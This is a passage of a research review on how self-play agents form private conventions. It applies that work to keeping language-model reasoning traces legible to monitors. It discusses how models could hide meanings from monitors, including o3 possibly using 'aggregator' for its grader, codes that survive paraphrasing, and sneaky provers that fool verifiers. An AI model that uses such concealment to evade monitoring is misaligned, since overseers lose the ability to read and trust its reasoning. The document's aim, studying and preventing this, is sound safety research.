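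Three quarters of level 5's gap came from a single convention, playing a card as soon as the partner gives a colour hint about it. Based on the hints' literal meaning, those plays should have failed 41.1% of the time, but they failed 0.8% of the time. People used this convention too, as well as one that the agents almost never used, in which a hint about one card means that the partner should play another. In the clearest version, people played a card that had received no hint, right after a colour hint about another card. Based on literal meaning, these plays should have failed 69.6% of the time, but they failed 5.7% of the time. Players on the website that supplied the games publish and teach a convention of this kind, called "finesse", so only people who haven't learned it would find it opaque.

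Fukushima and Puphal then tested how much level 5 relied on its conventions by forbidding certain plays. They compared the drop in score with the drop from blocking random plays equally often, because any interference does some damage. Blocking the immediate response to colour hints lowered the score by 2.03 points per game, and the agent made many of the blocked plays a turn later. When they blocked, one at a time, the eight categories that contributed most to the gap, the drops added up to 0.77 points. Blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84. An agent that can't use one signal can often use another, so a small drop from removing a single signal doesn't show that the signal was meaningless.

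This method would be difficult to apply to reasoning traces because, as Fukushima and Puphal note, it needs an exact literal baseline. Hanabi's rules determine what a colour hint guarantees, but no such rules exist for a word like "aggregator" in a trace. The best substitute is probably the same model before reinforcement learning, which still uses words roughly as people do. Researchers could pick tasks with checkable intermediate results, stop each trace just before one of those results, and compare how often the earlier model and the trained model predict it correctly.

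Suppose the trained model is right 95% of the time after the word "harbor" and the earlier model 55%, while after other words the figures are 90% and 85%. The gap is 40 points after "harbor" and 5 points elsewhere, so "harbor" would be a good candidate for a private convention. The comparison with other words is essential because the earlier model may also be worse at arithmetic. The result also needs to be checked on a second set of traces, because a search through thousands of words will turn up a few large gaps by chance. The blocking test is easier to adapt. Researchers could forbid the model to write "harbor" and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from forbidding equally common words.

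### Swapping a single word

Once we suspect that a word has a private meaning, the most direct test is to replace it in the trace and let the model continue to an answer. One replacement isn't enough to interpret the result. If we suspect that "harbor" means "subtotal", we could try a synonym for its ordinary meaning, a plain word for its suspected meaning, and an unrelated word. The table gives the expected effect on the answer under three explanations.

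| Replacement | "Harbor" means "subtotal" | "Harbor" is filler | Any edit disturbs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "port" | Often changes | Stays the same | Often changes |
| "subtotal" | Stays the same | Stays the same | Often changes |
| "garden" | Often changes | Stays the same | Often changes |

Only the first explanation predicts that "subtotal" will work and "port" won't. If the answer never changes, the word may be filler, but the model may also have recovered the meaning from the context or gone back to the question. If the answer always changes, the test can't distinguish a code from a fragile model. Even a clear result in the first column would show only what this model does with the word. To find out whether the convention is specific to one run, researchers would have to repeat the test on a sibling.

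Published experiments have so far covered parts of this design. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) secretly replaces every occurrence of one word in a chat model's unfinished reply with an unrelated word. The model then continues, and other models judge whether it remarks on the odd word, still answers correctly or loses track of what it was saying. This corresponds to the "garden" row, but with ordinary replies and ordinary words. Recording the model's reaction is a good idea for traces too, because if the model stops to comment on the strange word, distraction may have changed its answer.

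*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) offers a way to find candidates for the "subtotal" row. The researchers taught a model invented words, each linked to a kind of answer, and asked it for synonyms. They then put each synonym in a prompt and measured how much of the invented word's effect it reproduced. One synonym it gave for a word linked to wrong answers was "tiny", which few people would have guessed but which produced 24% of the effect. For a word linked to refusals, "nonfunctional" produced 44%. A model's explanation of a word can therefore be partly right and still look odd to an outsider. It can also be useless, as when o3 searched for ciphers in a string of its own vocabulary.

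Paraphrasing the whole trace is easier than testing one word, but the result is harder to interpret. In one version, researchers train one fresh model on the original traces and another on paraphrases, then compare the models. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) argues that either outcome is ambiguous. If the model trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code or lost ordinary content. If it does equally well, the original traces may have contained no code, or the paraphraser may have preserved it.

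*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) mentions a developer's experiment in which a base model learned about as well from paraphrased traces as from the originals. This is mild evidence against heavy reliance on exact wording. It is weaker evidence against familiar words having shifted meanings, because a paraphraser may leave a word like "aggregator" unchanged. The paper also notes that a weak paraphraser may miss things, while a copy of the model under test might cooperate with it, and that if paraphrasing is only occasional, a model could reason in a private code for a while and then state the result in plain words, which would survive the paraphrase.

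### Following a word through training

Researchers can also save the model at several points in training and record what a word refers to at each point. OpenAI's researchers did this by hand for "watchers" and a few similar words in o3. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tracks a single word, "wait", in reasoning models and concludes that the models inherited it.

The writer-by-reader table could help separate a new meaning from a new topic, which counts alone can't do. Its rows and columns would be checkpoints of one run, and its excerpts would all contain the suspect word. If the word's meaning has shifted, an early checkpoint should have trouble reading late traces that contain it, but not late traces on the same subject that don't. Running the comparison on siblings would test the other two claims. If the word shifts the same way in every run, the new meaning is probably a natural extension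 of the old one or a habit of the starting model. If it acquires different meanings in different runs, and each works equally well, the convention is arbitrary and specific to the run.

Another useful test is to give the failing reader a few dozen labelled examples. If it then catches up, it was only missing vocabulary, which is a much smaller problem for a monitor than a code it can't learn.

### Readers who don't know they have misread

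All the transfer scores above measure whether the reader gets the answer right, which is usually not what a monitor needs to know. A reader that takes o3's "aggregator" for a piece of software can still follow the calculation and report the right number. If o3 meant the process that grades it, the reader has missed what a monitor needs to find, yet the result still counts as a full gain in the table. A better test would ask readers about the trace itself, for example whether the model expects someone to check its work. Researchers would then need an independent way to establish the right answers to these questions.

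Games of Hanabi suggest how a confident misreading looks from outside. Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed games from an earlier study in which people had played with one of three AI partners. The cards people chose to play carried about the same literal risk with each partner, between 38% and 41%. People failed much less often than that with the two partners that chose hints by reasoning about intentions, but they failed 34.4% of the time with the third, which didn't. They took similar risks with the third partner even though its hints gave them much less useful information.

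Trained agents make the same mistake. When Fukushima and Puphal paired level 5 with level 1, level 5 kept playing cards right after colour hints, as it would with a copy of itself. Level 1's hints were not instructions to play, and level 5's failure rate on such plays rose from about 1% to 13.3%. In Hanabi, each of these errors loses the players a life, so they find out at once. A monitor that takes "aggregator" to mean a piece of software receives no penalty or correction.

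## Training rules that stop agents forming private conventions

Finding a private convention after training takes a lot of work, so research on zero-shot coordination mostly tries to stop conventions from forming. In this setting, developers work separately and agree only on a training rule. A good rule produces agents that work together the first time they are paired.

### Other-play

Other-play, the rule that Hu and colleagues (2020) proposed, makes one change to self-play. The agent still trains with a copy of itself, but the training program shuffles the copy's labels with a random symmetry $\phi$ of the game. Where self-play maximises $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, other-play looks for

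$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\right]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of known symmetries. At the start of each game, the program draws a new relabelling for each agent, and the agent sees and acts in that relabelled version of the game. In Hanabi, the colour that one agent sees as red might appear to its partner as blue.

In the lever game, $\Phi$ contains every way of reordering the nine 1-point levers, while the 0.9 lever stays where it is. Suppose an agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability $p$ and otherwise pulls a 1-point lever. After the shuffle, its partner's 1-point lever could be any of the nine, so the average reward is

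$$J_{OP} = 0.9\,p^2 + \tfrac{1}{9}(1-p)^2$$

Always pulling the fourth lever now earns only 0.11, and the best policy is $p = 1$, which earns 0.9. The formula also has a much lower peak at $p = 0$, so a learner that started with $p$ below about 0.11 could get stuck there. Hu and colleagues' agents did reach 0.9, both in training and with partners from other runs.

In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of reordering the five colours. Other-play raised the cross-play score of the twelve mixed agents from 2.52 to 15.32 and left their scores with their own partners almost unchanged. In another group, trained with the side task of predicting whether each card was playable, other-play raised the cross-play score from 17.65 to 22.07. The side task alone therefore helped more than other-play alone, probably because it made the agents focus on the cards themselves. In the test with people from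 a board game club, the other-play agent beat the self-play agent on 15 of 20 decks and tied on two.

Shuffling the colours only removes conventions that depend on a particular colour. One of Hu and colleagues' other-play agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". This convention survives the shuffle because it doesn't depend on which colour is named. Other-play agents also tend to agree on using number hints to mark playable cards. In a later experiment, Hu and colleagues (2021) found that other-play agents averaged 21.77 points with each other, but 4.05 with an agent trained to prefer colour hints and 8.55 with one trained to imitate people.

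Someone also has to supply the list of symmetries, which can be hard to compute. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) presents a method for learning relabellings that roughly preserve the average score, including some that do more than change names. Hanabi agents trained with eleven of these relabellings averaged 23.59 with relabelled partners. But a learned list may be incomplete, and even a complete one may not be enough. According to *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), as later researchers cite it, a game can have several policies that are optimal under other-play but incompatible with each other.

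Developers who agree to use other-play will still implement it differently. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters in the card game Yokai. They trained 22 versions of other-play with eight seeds each, varying details such as the type of network and how the learning rate changed. They dropped the eleven versions that played badly even with their own partners. Agents from the remaining versions averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. The small gap is encouraging, although one team wrote all the versions and tested them in only one game.

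### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning changes how an agent interprets its partner's past moves, whereas other-play changes the partner's labels. The agent assumes that a fixed reference policy $\pi_0$ made every past move, and that everyone will play the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. The first assumption is deliberately false. If $\pi_0$ is random, the agent can infer from a past move only what the rules guarantee.

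Write $h$ for what an agent has seen so far and $s$ for the full state of the game, including anything hidden. The belief $B_{\pi_0}(s \mid h)$ is how likely each state would be if $\pi_0$ had made all the past moves. The value of an action $a$ is then

$$Q(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim B_{\pi_0}(\cdot \mid h)}\left[R(s, a) + V^{\pi_1}(s')\right]$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $V^{\pi_1}$ is the later score if everyone follows $\pi_1$. The new policy prefers actions with higher values:

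$$\pi_1(a \mid h) \propto \exp\big(Q(a \mid h)/T\big)$$

With a small temperature $T$, it almost always takes the best action.

In Cat and Dog, suppose $\pi_0$ is random and Bob sees the light on. A random Alice would turn it on equally often for cats and dogs, so a guess is worth nothing on average, and Bob takes the safe 0.5 points. If the wall is gone, he can see the animal and earn 10. Alice can expect 0.5 points from using the light, 1 from ending the game and 5 from removing the wall, so she removes the wall. She would do the same in any other training run. Hu and colleagues prove that $\pi_0$ and $T$ determine $\pi_1$ uniquely, so in theory the random seed makes no difference.

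Hanabi has too many states for an exact calculation, so Hu and colleagues first used games played by $\pi_0$ to train a network to guess an agent's hidden hand. At each step of the main training, the program drew a possible hand from this network, simulated the agent's move and its partner's reply, and trained the agent on the simulated result.

Agents trained with a random reference (level 1) take hints literally. To bring conventions back, Hu and colleagues repeated the training with the level 1 policy as the new reference. Level 1 agents tend to give hints about useful cards, so a level 2 agent that sees a hint can infer that the card is probably worth playing. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way. Each run should arrive at the same conventions because each level depends only on the one below. The table gives average scores from five runs.

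| Level | Own partner | Partner from another run | Agent that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first step up, and it carries over to the agent that imitates people. But the levels are less uniform in practice than in theory. Agents learn some situations poorly because they are rare in training, and the errors at each level pass to the next and grow. In Cat and Dog, the higher levels began to differ between runs.

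Off-belief learning doesn't help when both players move at once, because there is no past move to interpret. Hu and colleagues suggest having the players move in order and hiding the first move from the second player. In the lever game, this makes the agents consistent, but they still score poorly. The second player assumes that the first chose at random, so it values each 1-point lever at 0.10 and the 0.9-point lever at 0.09. It therefore spreads its choices over the nine 1-point levers, the first player does best by doing the same, and they average 0.11 points.

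The rule also blocks messages that carry no penalty for the sender, such as Alice's light. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) points out that this is a handicap in a game of hints and guesses, where players can coordinate only through such messages. A reasoning trace also consists of messages that carry no penalty, so a random reference would be a poor choice for it.

### Levels that train together

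K-level reasoning also builds a series of policies from a random one, but each level simply learns to play well with the level below:

$$\pi_k = \arg\max_\pi J(\pi, \pi_{k-1})$$

A level 1 agent in k-level reasoning thus expects its partner to keep playing at random, whereas a level 1 agent in off-belief learning expects sensible play from now on. In Cat and Dog, removing the wall is pointless if Bob will guess at random. Hu and colleagues (2021) tested a close relative of k-level reasoning in this game and found that level 1 ended the game for 1 point, while higher levels moved directly to arbitrary codes using the light. In the lever game, all nine 1-point levers are equally good against a random partner, so level 1 picks one arbitrarily and each higher level copies that choice.

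When Hu and colleagues tried k-level reasoning in Hanabi in 2020, its cross-play score never rose above 2.5. Cui and colleagues scored much higher by improving the engineering and changing the training schedule. They first trained five levels one after another, for 24 hours each, so each level learned the quirks of a partner that no longer changed. The fifth level averaged 22.77 with the fourth level from its own run but only 17.04 with fourth levels from other runs, and the team lost all its lives in about 20% of games instead of 0.4%.

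They then trained all five levels at once, for 24 hours in total. Every level starts out playing almost at random and keeps changing during training, so an agent has little chance to adapt to the quirks of the level below it. The corresponding scores were 23.47 and 23.16, and fewer than 1% of games ended with all lives lost. When two fifth-level agents from different runs played together, their average score rose from 17.17 to 22.14. A final agent, trained to play with all the levels, scored 23.29 with partners from other runs.

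K-level reasoning needs only an agreed starting policy, not a list of symmetries or simulated hands. But it doesn't guarantee that agents will avoid arbitrary choices, and in the lever game these can begin at the first level.

### Training with varied partners

Another way to stop an agent relying on one partner's habits is to give it many partners. If $\mathcal{P}$ is a pool of partners, the agent maximises its average score over the pool:

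$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[J(\pi, \pi')\right]$$

The methods differ mainly in how they fill the pool. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes several. Fictitious co-play trains pairs with different seeds and keeps copies from the start, middle and end of training, so the pool includes both beginners and experts. Another method rewards variety across the whole pool, and a third gives each partner random extra rewards so that it develops its own preferences. In *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) measure how differently the policies play and train the pool to increase that difference. In Hanabi, this led to better cross-play than either ordinary self-play or training with a pool that was not trained to be diverse.

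Any-Play is meant for a harder test in which an agent's partners may have trained under a different rule. It rewards agents for developing varied ways of playing, so they encounter more conventions in training.

A pool can prepare an agent only for the kinds of partner it contains. In the lever game, a pool of ordinary self-play partners would never teach an agent to pull the 0.9 lever. In larger games, the agent may not learn to play well with anyone. Chirra and colleagues list results for six Overcooked V2 kitchens, in which agents trained by fictitious co-play averaged 22 to 95 points with their own partners and 1 to 46 with partners from other runs. Ordinary self-play agents scored at least 145 with their own partners in every kitchen.

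Some researchers doubt that agents should avoid conventions, so they prefer to train them with varied partners. *ConventionPlay* (2026) argues that people often settle on habits from their own experience, even when the game has an obvious neutral solution. It therefore trains agents to find out which conventions a partner can follow and to use them.

### Strong entropy regularisation

The newest rule is also the simplest. Entropy measures how random a choice is, and developers often add a small bonus for it so that agents keep trying new moves. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that a larger bonus can also prevent arbitrary codes. Their agents learn by following

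$$\nabla J(\pi) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla\, \text{Ent}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus and $h_t$ is what the agents have seen by step $t$.

The simplified light game shows why this works. Its average reward was $10xy$, where $x$ and $y$ measure how strongly Alice and Bob lean towards one code. Close to zero, and leaving out a constant, the reward plus the entropy bonus is approximately

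$$10xy - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}(x^2 + y^2)$$

If Alice and Bob both lean by $x$ in the same direction, the push on each is $(10 - \alpha)x$. A small accidental leaning therefore grows into a code if $\alpha$ is below 10 and shrinks back to zero if $\alpha$ is above 10.

Forkel and colleagues prove that every cooperative game with finitely many states, moves and steps has such a threshold. Above it, training reaches the same policy from any starting point, and that policy treats symmetric options alike without anyone having to list the symmetries. The proof assumes a separate adjustable number for every action in every possible history, exact gradients and infinitely small steps. An earlier version also covered ordinary noisy steps, but the researchers found a mistake in that part and now offer it as a conjecture. Neural networks don't satisfy the proof's assumptions, so the evidence for neural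 networks comes from experiments.

Agents trained this way still act somewhat randomly, so after training, Forkel and colleagues made each agent always take its most likely action. Each cell in the table gives the Hanabi score with an agent's own partners, then with partners from other runs. The larger bonus was $\alpha = 0.05$, or 0.08 with five players.

| Players | $\alpha = 0.01$ | Larger bonus |
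|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 / 15.45 | 24.48 / 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 / 3.57 | 24.48 / 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 / 0.31 | 24.34 / 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 / 0.32 | 23.32 / 21.27 |

A standard algorithm with one setting changed scored 24.45 with two players, beating all the earlier specialised methods. A run took more than 40 hours, compared with more than 240 for six levels of off-belief learning.

Above the threshold, however, agents may be too random to coordinate. In Forkel and colleagues' version of Cat and Dog, removing the wall loses 3 points, and a strong bonus leads Alice to remove it. When the researchers raised this penalty to 8, removing the wall would still have earned 2 points overall, compared with 1 for ending the game. But Bob was now too random to name the animal reliably, so Alice ended the game. In Yokai, the gap between runs closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents couldn't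 learn to play well.

They also describe a game like the lever game, with two levers worth 3 points and one worth 2. A nearly random partner pulls all three about equally often, so the 3-point levers look better. The agents split their choices between those two and average 1.5, when both pulling the third would earn them 2. By the same reasoning, agents trained with strong entropy regularization would average only 0.11 in the original lever game.

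### What each rule requires

The lever scores below for the last four rules are calculations from the rules. The Hanabi scores are for two players from different runs.

| Rule | Required in advance | Lever game with a stranger | Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | A list of symmetries | 0.90 | 22.07 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | A reference policy and a simulator | 0.11 | 23.76 |
| K-level, with a final agent trained on all levels | A starting policy | 0.11 | 23.29 |
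| Varied partners | A supply of partners | 0.11 | – |
| Strong entropy | A suitable bonus, found by trial | 0.11 | 24.45 |

Other-play is the only rule that solves the lever game, yet it has the lowest Hanabi score. In the lever game, an agent can work out the right choice from the symmetries alone. In Hanabi, agents can form many conventions that have nothing to do with swapping colours, and taking hints literally is a good alternative to using codes. The Hanabi scores come from different networks and learning algorithms, so small differences between them don't mean much.

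Agents that play well with partners from other training runs may still play poorly with people. Chirra and colleagues paired several kinds of agent with bots trained on human games. Agents trained with a strong entropy bonus averaged 24.43 with partners from other runs but only 11.64 with these bots. Agents with a weak bonus scored 13.60 with the bots, so the stronger bonus made separate runs more compatible without making the agents better partners for humanlike players. Hu and colleagues' off-belief agents scored 19.70 with the bots. A newer version of off-belief learning scored higher between runs but only 14.92 with the bots. If the same happened with reasoning traces, models from separate runs could understand each other's traces well while a person understood very little.

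Chirra and colleagues got the best results with the bots trained on human games by pointing training towards conventions that people already use. They took a program that GPT-6 Astra had written from the published Hanabi conventions, and trained a neural agent by self-play with a strong entropy bonus and an extra term that encourages it to make the program's moves:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{self-play}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}$$

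At $\lambda = 0.2$, the agents averaged 24.14 with partners from other runs, 21.75 with the bots trained on human games, and 21.97 with a bot that follows the published conventions. Agents trained with strong entropy alone averaged 4.41 with the convention-following bot.

### What the rules would mean for reasoning traces

All the experiments above used games, so applying these rules to reasoning traces is extrapolation. The main difficulty is that English is itself a convention. If a rule made a model treat all equivalent signals alike, nothing would favor "subtotal" over "harbor" as the word for a subtotal. Rules for traces therefore need to preserve the ordinary meanings of English words while preventing private ones.

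**Other-play** would need a list of symmetries, and no such list is known for language. Under outcome reward, almost any two words can swap roles, but training with all these swaps would ruin the trace. In the example with 391, suppose the training program swapped "prime" and "composite" half the time between writing and reading. The model's accuracy would be 0.5, the average of 0.86 and 0.14, so the model would do better to ignore the trace.

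A more useful version would change the wording but keep its ordinary meaning. If $\rho$ is a random paraphrase, training would maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho\Big[\sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, \rho(z))\Big]$$

A paraphraser might turn "subtotal 12" into "running total 12", which the model could still use, and "harbor 12" into "port 12", which would break the code. Conventions that don't depend on exact wording would survive, just as "any colour hint means play your fifth card" survived other-play in Hanabi. For example, a model could encode a meaning in the order of two steps, and a paraphraser that kept the order would preserve it. A word like "aggregator" would also survive if the paraphraser didn't change it.

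**Off-belief learning** needs a reference policy, and the pretrained model is the obvious candidate. The model being trained would then have to read its own notes as if the pretrained model had written them. It would gain by writing "subtotal", because a subtotal in ordinary text is usually something to add to, but it would get nothing from giving "harbor" a private meaning. A KL penalty discourages all unusual text, whereas off-belief learning would allow an unusual argument as long as the ordinary meanings of its words were enough to follow it.

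Developers could then repeat the process with the new model as the reference. Shorthand might return, but in stages, and a monitor could learn each stage from the previous one. However, the pretrained model might misread a correct argument that it could never have written, which would hold back training on hard problems. It is also unclear what the model should be uncertain about, since it already has the question and much of its own earlier work, whereas a Hanabi player has to guess a hidden hand. A separate, frozen reader that sees only part of this information would be easier to build, and would resemble the fixed listener that Lazaridou and colleagues used.

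K-level reasoning would require a series of models, each writing for the one below, with the pretrained model at the bottom. Training several frontier models at once would be expensive. A less expensive method, based on the work of Cui and colleagues, is to keep changing the reader during training, for instance by rotating through recent checkpoints, so that the writer can't adapt to one reader's quirks. But those checkpoints share a history with the writer, so they might also share its private conventions.

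**Varied partners** would be varied readers. A trace $z$ could earn the average probability that $M$ different models give the correct answer after reading it:

$$R(z) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi_j(y \mid x, z)$$

Suitable reader models are easier to find than Hanabi partners, since many companies release models. The readers should stay frozen, because if they trained alongside the writer they could come to share its private code. The training program would also have to remove the final answer from the trace, or the writer could lead every reader to that answer just by stating it. Readers trained on similar data may all be able to interpret something that a person can't, so some tests with people would still be necessary.

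**Strong entropy regularisation** looks like the worst fit. Suppose a model has $N$ possible next tokens and $u$ gives them all equal probability. Then

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, u) = \ln N - \text{Ent}(\pi)$$

An entropy bonus is therefore equivalent, at each step, to a penalty for moving away from random text. A strong bonus would pull a model away from English as well as from any private code. Replacing $u$ with the pretrained model gives the usual KL penalty, which pulls the model towards ordinary language. A strong enough KL penalty might also lead separate runs to the same solution, but Forkel and colleagues' proof covers only entropy, and with a penalty that strong the model might learn very little.

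A small experiment could test other-play on reasoning traces without a list of symmetries for the whole language. Researchers could add a few meaningless tokens to a model's vocabulary, as Ramji and colleagues did, which would start out interchangeable. They would train some copies of the model normally and others with the new tokens shuffled between writing and reading. If other-play works as it does in Cat and Dog, the models trained with shuffling should stop giving the tokens fixed private meanings and use words instead. A model could still use a new token if it first defined it in words and the shuffle stayed the same throughout the trace, but then a monitor could read the definition too.

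## Keeping reasoning traces readable during training

DeepSeek's R1-Zero produced unreadable traces. To address this in the next model, R1, the company fine-tuned it on readable traces before reinforcement learning and added a reward for keeping to one language, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. Other researchers have added a second model to the training loop that must follow or check the first model's reasoning.

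### Starting from readable traces

Before training R1 with reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its starting point. If so, fine-tuning a model on readable reasoning first should make its later traces more likely to be readable.

R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and R1-Zero scored 77.9%. R1 also had extra rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the readable start. Creating all of R1's fine-tuning data took about 5,000 hours of processor time, compared with 101,000 for training R1-Zero.

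However, traces that start out readable can become less readable during training. DeepSeek took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from the same starting examples and trained it further by reinforcement learning without a language reward. The model mixed languages more and more as training went on.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, report a worse decline. They took a model from the GPT-4 family, lightly fine-tuned on mathematics that included human-written proofs, and rewarded it only for correct answers to school-level word problems. Its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

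Developers can also take the starting traces from an older model. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models on 800,000 examples to pass on R1's way of reasoning. This method can give several models readable traces to start from, but it can also spread private conventions. GPT-5 probably got "illusions" and "overshadow" from o3 this way. A convention that spreads like this is no longer specific to one training run, but people outside the company still can't understand it.

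### Penalties for leaving ordinary language

DeepSeek's language reward is the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

The company adds this language reward directly to the rest of the reward. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a model that switches from half-English traces to fully English ones earns another half point, which is a strong incentive. In the test with the 7-billion-parameter model, the language reward kept the language stable throughout training. Mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly.

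The reward works against language mixing, but "harbor 12 harbor 4 velvet 16" would still get the maximum score because every word in it is English.

A KL penalty is more general, because it discourages any text that the starting model would be unlikely to write, but it restrains a model's wording more directly than its meaning. Suppose that at one point in a trace, the starting model writes "aggregator" 1% of the time and "harbor" one time in a million. Training then raises one of these words to 3% and gives it the private meaning "the process that grades me". The KL divergence at that point is about 0.28 if the word is "harbor" but only 0.013 if it is "aggregator". The penalty is about twenty times smaller for the word that already fitted the sentence, even though the private meaning is the same.

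The penalty also applies to whatever the model writes next, so a new meaning affects the penalty somewhat. But suppose the private meaning raises the model's chance of a correct answer from 50% to 95%. The divergence for the answer is then about 0.49, the same as if better arithmetic had produced the improvement. A penalty strong enough to prevent the private meaning would also prevent the better arithmetic. Sullivan and Koller make the related argument that the interpretation of a trace can drift while its wording stays the same.

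In practice, the penalty for drifting from the reference model is often weak. DeepSeek used a coefficient of 0.001 for both R1-Zero and the first stage of R1's reinforcement learning. Every 400 steps, it also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so its reference model was replaced about 25 times, and each replacement removed the penalty on earlier drift. This method slows drift but doesn't limit the total. Kirchner and colleagues kept the starting model as their reference throughout, but their penalty was also small and didn't keep the solutions readable.

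### A verifier that checks the solution

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was to reward solutions that a much smaller model could check. The larger model, called the prover, writes a solution, and the smaller one, called the verifier, scores how likely the solution is to be correct. A prompt tells the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". Each round of training has two stages:

1. The researchers train a new verifier on correct and incorrect solutions, some from the starting prover and some from the provers of earlier rounds.
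2. They train the prover by reinforcement learning. In the helpful role it earns most for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.

The next verifier then learns from the new solutions, including the convincing wrong ones. Without the sneaky role, the verifier would have much less training in catching subtle mistakes.

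The researchers also tested whether people could check the solutions, giving contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. As training that rewarded only correctness went on, the contractors became slower and less accurate, especially on problems that the prover couldn't reliably solve. With the prover-verifier method, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions over successive rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and the prover solved many more problems than that model had. It still solved fewer than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

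The contractors had never trained with the prover, so this is close to a cross-play test with people. The test covers only school-level mathematics, and the time limit makes any long solution hard to check. Some of the difference may therefore arise because the prover solves every problem several times rather than because its language is strange.

The verifier learns from the prover's own solutions, so it could pick up a private code. If all the solutions used "harbor" for a subtotal, a verifier trained on thousands of them might well learn the word. Kirchner and colleagues made this harder by starting each verifier from the same weights and keeping some of the starting prover's solutions in its training data. The verifier's small size probably helped too. When they used a verifier as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to read. A verifier one ten-thousandth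 of the prover's size didn't work either, perhaps because it was too weak to check the solutions. They caution that better training settings might have made both sizes work.

They also tried a reward that put more weight on whether the answer was right or wrong, and training went less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell right answers from wrong ones without checking the mathematics. If so, the style had become a convention between prover and verifier.

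A further variant rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. The prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20%, although this generally took longer against the better-trained verifiers of later rounds. The blog post *Tuning chain of thought on questions with verifiable answers* argues that outcome reward only teaches a model to persuade itself. Its author proposes rewarding traces that persuade a diverse group of other agents, much as varied partners discourage private codes in games. The author expects correct answers to win without any reward for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues' result suggests that this expectation is too optimistic, at least with one weak verifier. The post reports no experiment with a diverse group.

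### Answering from the trace alone

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, do without a second model. Their model reads the question and writes a trace. The training program then removes the question, and the same model has to predict the answer from the trace alone. The reward compares its prediction with that of a frozen copy of the starting model, which uses a trace of its own:

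$$R = \ln \pi(y \mid z) - \ln \pi_0(y \mid z_0)$$

Here $z$ is the new trace and $z_0$ is the frozen model's trace. The model gets a higher reward when its trace makes the correct answer $y$ more probable.

The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of word problems (GSM8K and SVAMP), school science questions (ARC-Challenge), a multiple-choice test of knowledge (MMLU), and sums of fifteen numbers.

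| Task | Before training | Trained with question visible | Trained with trace alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| SVAMP | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |
| Sums | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| Average | 19.2% | 70.2% | 66.6% |

Hiding the question lowers the average by 3.6 percentage points, mostly because of MMLU. A trace of at most 150 tokens may be too short to hold both the reasoning and the relevant parts of a multiple-choice question. On GSM8K, a simpler version of the training method reached 62.2% with the question hidden, so the training algorithm may cause some of the loss there.

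The method makes the model depend more on its trace. When Viteri and colleagues damaged the traces, the trace-only models lost an average of 8.9 percentage points more accuracy than the models that had access to the question.

But a model can depend on a trace without writing it in ordinary language. Hiding the question puts the model in the position of Bob in Cat and Dog, who has to get all his information from the signal. The reader also learns alongside the writer, so it can learn any code the writer starts to use.

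Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle hide the question or the answer in an unnatural code. To discourage this, they rely on the model's existing habits and a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1, a hundred times the coefficient DeepSeek used.

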